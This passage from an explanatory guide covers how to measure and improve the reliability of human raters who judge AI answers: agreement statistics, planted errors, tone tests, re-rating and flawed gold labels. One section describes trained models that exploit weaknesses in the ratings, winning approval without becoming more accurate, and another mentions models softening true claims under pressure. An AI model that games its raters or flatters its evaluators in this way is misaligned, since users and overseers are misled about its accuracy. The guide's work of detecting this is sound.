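| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | People in the same occupation | 71% |

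Weighted kappa penalizes wide disagreements more than narrow ones, and an intraclass correlation is interpreted similarly. Macro-F1 treats one grader's verdicts as the standard, scores the other grader separately on "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this keeps the more common verdict from dominating. Two graders who assigned verdicts at random, with the same rate of "met", would score 0.5, and the two raters in the first table would score 0.72. The physicians' scores of 0.57 to 0.73 therefore range from barely better than chance to about as good as those two raters.

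These figures can't be ranked against each other. The experts in Alnasser's study agreed on 77.5 percent of judgments, and so did the HealthBench physicians. But kappa was 0.58 for the experts and, by a rough calculation from the published HealthBench figures, a little under 0.4 for the physicians, who had only two verdicts to choose from. The physicians' AC1 would be about 0.65. Some figures are also imprecise. Chi's 0.40 comes from 60 replies and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64.

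Raters agree on what they can see at a glance, such as refusals in Hosking's study or explicit apologies in Alnasser's (kappa 0.91). Agreement falls when they have to look something up or infer what an answer implies. A manager who requires a kappa of 0.8 on every question will therefore be tempted to remove the important questions or make them coarser. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "kept the claim" with "softened it", and "dropped the claim" with "replaced it", kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.67. But with the merged labels, researchers can no longer tell whether a model softened a true claim under pressure, which a test for sycophancy should record.

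Low agreement may also come more from the questions than from the raters. In HealthBench, differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4 percent where the uncertainty was purely medical and 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain. Filling in missing details should therefore reduce disagreement more than replacing raters, although missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

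#### Comparing an AI grader with people

Ortu's team reports that three AI graders' majority verdict agreed more with the human majority (AC1 0.724) than the humans agreed with one another (0.56), and concludes that the AI graders are at least as consistent as people. This comparison favors the AI graders, because a majority verdict contains less random error than one person's. Chi and colleagues found a similar result but warn that it doesn't show the AI outperforming the experts. In GDPval, an AI grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

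*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer way to measure human raters. Three senior physicians judged 159 AI answers, and the researchers scored each physician against the verdicts of the other two, so no one's own verdict could raise their score. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided. The rule for accepting the AI grader was more lenient. The grader passed if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because smaller samples produce wider intervals.

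### Planting errors

The most direct way to test whether raters notice falsehoods is to plant some in the answers they rate. An expert takes answers that have passed a careful check, makes one claim false in some of them, and mixes them all into the raters' ordinary work. The manager then counts how many altered answers the raters reject and how many unaltered ones they reject by mistake.

Suppose raters catch 75 percent of planted errors and wrongly fail 10 percent of accurate answers. If 100 of every 1,000 real answers are false, these raters will fail 75 false answers and 90 accurate ones, so more than half of the answers they teach a model to avoid will be accurate.

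Attention checks are no substitute for this test, since Hosking's crowd workers passed them and still missed many factual errors.

The planted errors should be of several kinds, including invented sources, reversed causes, dropped qualifiers and missing warnings, because raters may be good at catching one kind and poor at another, as Beck's crowd workers were. There should also be many of them, because a detection rate estimated from a few cases is imprecise. Chi's lay raters identified 18 of 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 75 percent. At the same rate, 100 cases would narrow the interval to about 50 to 69 percent.

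Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors raters missed. If raters catch 60 of 80 planted errors and find 30 real errors in the same batch, there were probably about 40 real errors, so they missed about 10. This estimate of missed errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, as they may well be when someone has just changed a date. It is better to plant false claims that models made and experts later caught.

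### Changing only the wording

The tone test from the training session can also run during normal work, with each rater seeing either the confident or the cautious version of an answer. Both versions should be rewrites of one answer, because texts written separately may also differ in how many claims they make, as Hosking's did. The cautious version should express doubt about the speaker's knowledge ("I'm not sure, but...") and leave the claim itself unchanged, because adding "may" can turn a false claim into a defensible one.

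These invented results show what to look for.

| Version | False answers passed | True answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 45% | 95% |
| Cautious | 25% | 80% |

The gap between true and false answers is about the same in both rows, 50 and 55 points, so raters can tell them apart equally well in either tone. They pass more of all the answers that sound sure, true or false. A manager who looked only at the false answers might wrongly conclude that raters check confident answers less carefully. Showing checkers the claims in plain, uniform text would probably help more than giving them more practice in fact-checking. If the gap had shrunk in the confident row, the raters would be checking less, and the manager should look at their time limits and evidence notes.

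The same method works for length, headings and number of citations, if only one changes at a time. It also shows whether blinding has worked. In GDPval, the researchers removed model names from the files, but Grok sometimes named itself and other models had recognizable styles. Rewriting a sample of answers in a neutral style would show how much these clues affect the scores.

### Rating old answers again

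Raters' standards can change over months as they get tired, learn from colleagues or get used to better models. If their standards all change together, they can still agree with each other. A manager can detect the change by mixing previously rated answers into current work and comparing the new ratings with the old ones, using the same version of the form.

Suppose raters re-rate 100 spring answers in the autumn and change 12 verdicts. If six go from pass to fail and six the other way, the raters are somewhat inconsistent but no harsher. If ten go from pass to fail and two the other way, their standards have probably tightened, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4 percent of the time. Spring and autumn scores then can't be compared without an adjustment, and a new model might look worse only because it was rated later.

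Few projects collect repeat grades from the same rater. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences of opinion and how much would vary from one day to the next. They cite a study in which pathologists gave the same diagnosis only 53 percent of the time when they looked again at biopsies with a borderline abnormality. When raters are that inconsistent, a disagreement between two of them is weak evidence of a lasting difference of opinion.

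The interval between rating sessions should be long enough for raters to forget their verdicts. The radiology study described below left 28 days, a reasonable minimum for distinctive items.

### More accurate or better liked

Ratings that pass these tests may still train a model badly, because training favors answers that score well, including any that exploit weaknesses the tests missed. The developer should test the model on new questions before and after training. One group of raters says how much they like the answers, and checkers use sources to decide whether the answers are true. The checkers must be independent of the rating scheme, because if the same raters judge both, a mistake they share will look like an improvement in accuracy.

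If approval and accuracy both rise, the scheme is working. If approval rises while accuracy stays flat, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the ratings may be rewarding something other than truth. Critics later found faults in that study's code, so the developer should first rule out similar ones by confirming that the model had enough information to find the right answer and that the reward model was given everything it needed to recognize one.

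A cheaper version of the test skips training the model that writes the answers. That model writes 16 answers to each of several hundred questions with known answers, and the reward model ranks them. If the ratings favor accurate answers, the top-ranked answers will be right more often than answers picked at random. If the top-ranked answers are only longer and more assertive, the developer finds the problem before paying for a training run. The full test is still needed, because training can produce kinds of answers that the original model would never write.

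### When the gold labels are wrong

Planted errors, entry tests and accuracy checks all work only if someone knows the right answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much this matters. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI assistant. They then scored the same decisions against two sets of labels, one supplied with the public image collection and one from a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

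| | Public labels, 50 images | Panel's labels, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Students with the AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Was the AI's benefit statistically significant? | Yes | Not in the main analysis |

The rise in the students' score doesn't necessarily mean they were better than the public labels had suggested. The researchers left out 23 images that the panel judged indeterminate. The disease was present in 21 of the remaining 27 images, so a student who said "yes" every time would have scored 77.8 percent. Giving healthy and diseased knees equal weight lowers the students' unaided score to 76.4 percent. The rest of the rise comes from dropping the hardest images and from five images that were labeled healthy in the public data but that the panel judged diseased.

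The panel may not have been right either. Its members' grades barely agreed before they discussed the images (kappa 0.181 on the five-point scale and 0.381 on whether the disease was present). Their grades were also more severe on average than the public labels. Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the results differed between two expert standards, not that one corrected the other.

The researchers had trained the AI assistant on public labels from the same collection. Seeing its verdict raised the students' scores by 7.7 points on the images the panel found indeterminate, but by only 2.5 points on the others. On the indeterminate images, the AI was steering students towards the public label, and the scoring counted that as accuracy. A developer could make the same mistake by training an AI fact-checker on gold labels and then using similar labels to test the people it assists. Conclusions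 about whom to hire are just as sensitive to the choice of labels. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate by the public labels, but not by the panel's.

Random mistakes in gold labels mostly narrow the gaps between raters' scores. If a tenth of the labels are wrong and raters make unrelated mistakes, a rater who is right 95 percent of the time will score 86 percent and one who is right 75 percent of the time will score 70 percent. The better rater still scores higher, but the order can reverse if the label writers share a false belief with some raters. A rater who is wrong on exactly the same tenth of items as the labels scores 100 percent, while one who gets everything right scores 90 percent.

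Gold sets should therefore have an "indeterminate" label, and the manager should calculate results three times, with those items left out, counted as true, and counted as false. Baltay and colleagues did this, and the AI's benefit was not significant in the main analysis under any of the three rules. A second panel should label a sample of the items without seeing the first panel's verdicts. The manager should first recheck items that the best raters "fail" while citing a source, because those are the most likely to have a wrong label.
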